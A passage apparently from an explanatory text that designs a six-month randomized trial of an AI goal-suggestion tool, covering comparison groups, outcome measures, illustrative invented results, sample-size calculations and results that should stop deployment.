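| No suggestions | Her own answers and a blank page | Write goals or adopt none |
| Finished goals | Four complete goals | Accept or decline each one |
| Editable options | The same four ideas, with reasons for and against | Change, combine or reject them, or write her own |

All three groups should get the same reminders, since feeling accountable can increase progress whatever the goal. People with editable options get both reasons and the freedom to edit, so the trial wouldn't show which of these made a difference. Adding a fourth group that could edit but saw no reasons would help separate the two effects, but the trial would need more people.

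The main result could be the share of people who, after six months, have acted on at least one of their goals and still endorse it. An interviewer who doesn't know which group the person was in should ask about this. The share should be calculated from everyone the program assigned, because counting only people who accepted a goal would leave out those who found none worth accepting. These invented results show how acceptance can be higher in the group with the worse outcome.

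| Out of every 100 people | No suggestions | Finished goals | Editable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a goal on the first day | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Had acted on a goal and still endorsed it after six months | 52 | 45 | 56 |

Finished goals would be accepted most often and have the worst result after six months. The measure counts someone who sensibly adopted no new goal as a failure, so the interviewer should also ask whether she is content without one.

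To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 people

at the end. Chi and colleagues lost 29% of their participants in two weeks. If this trial lost 40% in six months, it would have to start with about 640 people per group, or roughly 1,900 in all. The researchers should try hard to reach people who stop replying, since those who regret their goals may be the least willing to talk about them.

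### What to measure, and when

Each stage of the trial can reveal something different.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The same day | Whether the person can state the hours, cost and main drawback of each goal; ownership and self-concordance; what she changed or rejected; whether any goal breaks a recorded value |
| After two to six weeks | What she has done, checked where possible against evidence such as an enrolment record; actual hours compared with the estimate; goals she has dropped, and why |
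| After six and twelve months | Whether she still endorses each goal; progress on each desire; broken values; money spent; changes in her wants; whether she can set a goal without the suggester |

The reasons for dropping goals matter more than the number dropped. "It never felt like mine" suggests a problem with how the suggester presented the goal. "It took twelve hours a week" suggests a bad estimate of the time needed, while "I found something better" may not be a problem at all.

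Pursuing a goal may change a person's desires and values, so at the later interviews each person should judge her goals both by the desires and values she recorded at the start and by those she has now. The group with no suggestions shows how much people's wants change anyway. If recognition becomes less important to people in all three groups, the suggester probably isn't the cause. If this happens only among people who received suggestions, the designer should check what the suggester told them against the standards for manipulation. The comparison works only for groups, since nobody can observe what Ana would have wanted without the suggester.

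A charity can use most of these measures, but its trustees would have to say whether they still endorse a goal, and the staff who carry it out may disagree. For a program that manages a budget, psychological ownership has no clear meaning. The people responsible for the program would judge whether its new goals still fit their instructions.

### Results that should stop deployment

The firm should decide before the trial which results would stop it from releasing the suggester. Once the firm has seen that 90% of users accept a goal, it will be more likely to explain away bad results.

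The trial should stop immediately if false information causes a serious loss, such as someone resigning for a job that doesn't exist. The same applies if there is clear evidence that people who receive suggestions break their own recorded values more often than people who don't. If more people with "never borrow" in their records take out loans after using the suggester, a high average satisfaction score doesn't make up for it.

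Other results should prevent release until the designer has fixed the cause and run the trial again:

- After six months, fewer people endorse their goals than in the group with no suggestions.
- People with low self-efficacy do worse with suggestions, even if the average user does better.
- Ratings or sales rise while endorsement falls.
- The ownership test shows that the suggester favours the designer's products.

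Low acceptance on the first day shouldn't stop deployment, and neither should a drop in commitment after people learn what a goal involves. Both may mean that the suggester is giving people enough information to say no.

A trial can miss a harm that exists. With 385 people per group at the end, the 95% interval for a difference in endorsement would extend about 7 percentage points either way, so a finding of no difference would still be compatible with a loss of 5 points, or one user in 20. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large when the true difference is zero, the trial would need about 1,570 people per group at the end.

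A successful trial also applies only to the version it tested. As the informal comparison of eight AI tools suggested, a prompt that works well with one version of a model may not work well with the next. If the firm changes the model or the prompt, it should repeat the quick tests before release and follow a new group of users for six months. It could also keep withholding suggestions at first from a small random group of volunteers, so that it has a comparison group for the next version.
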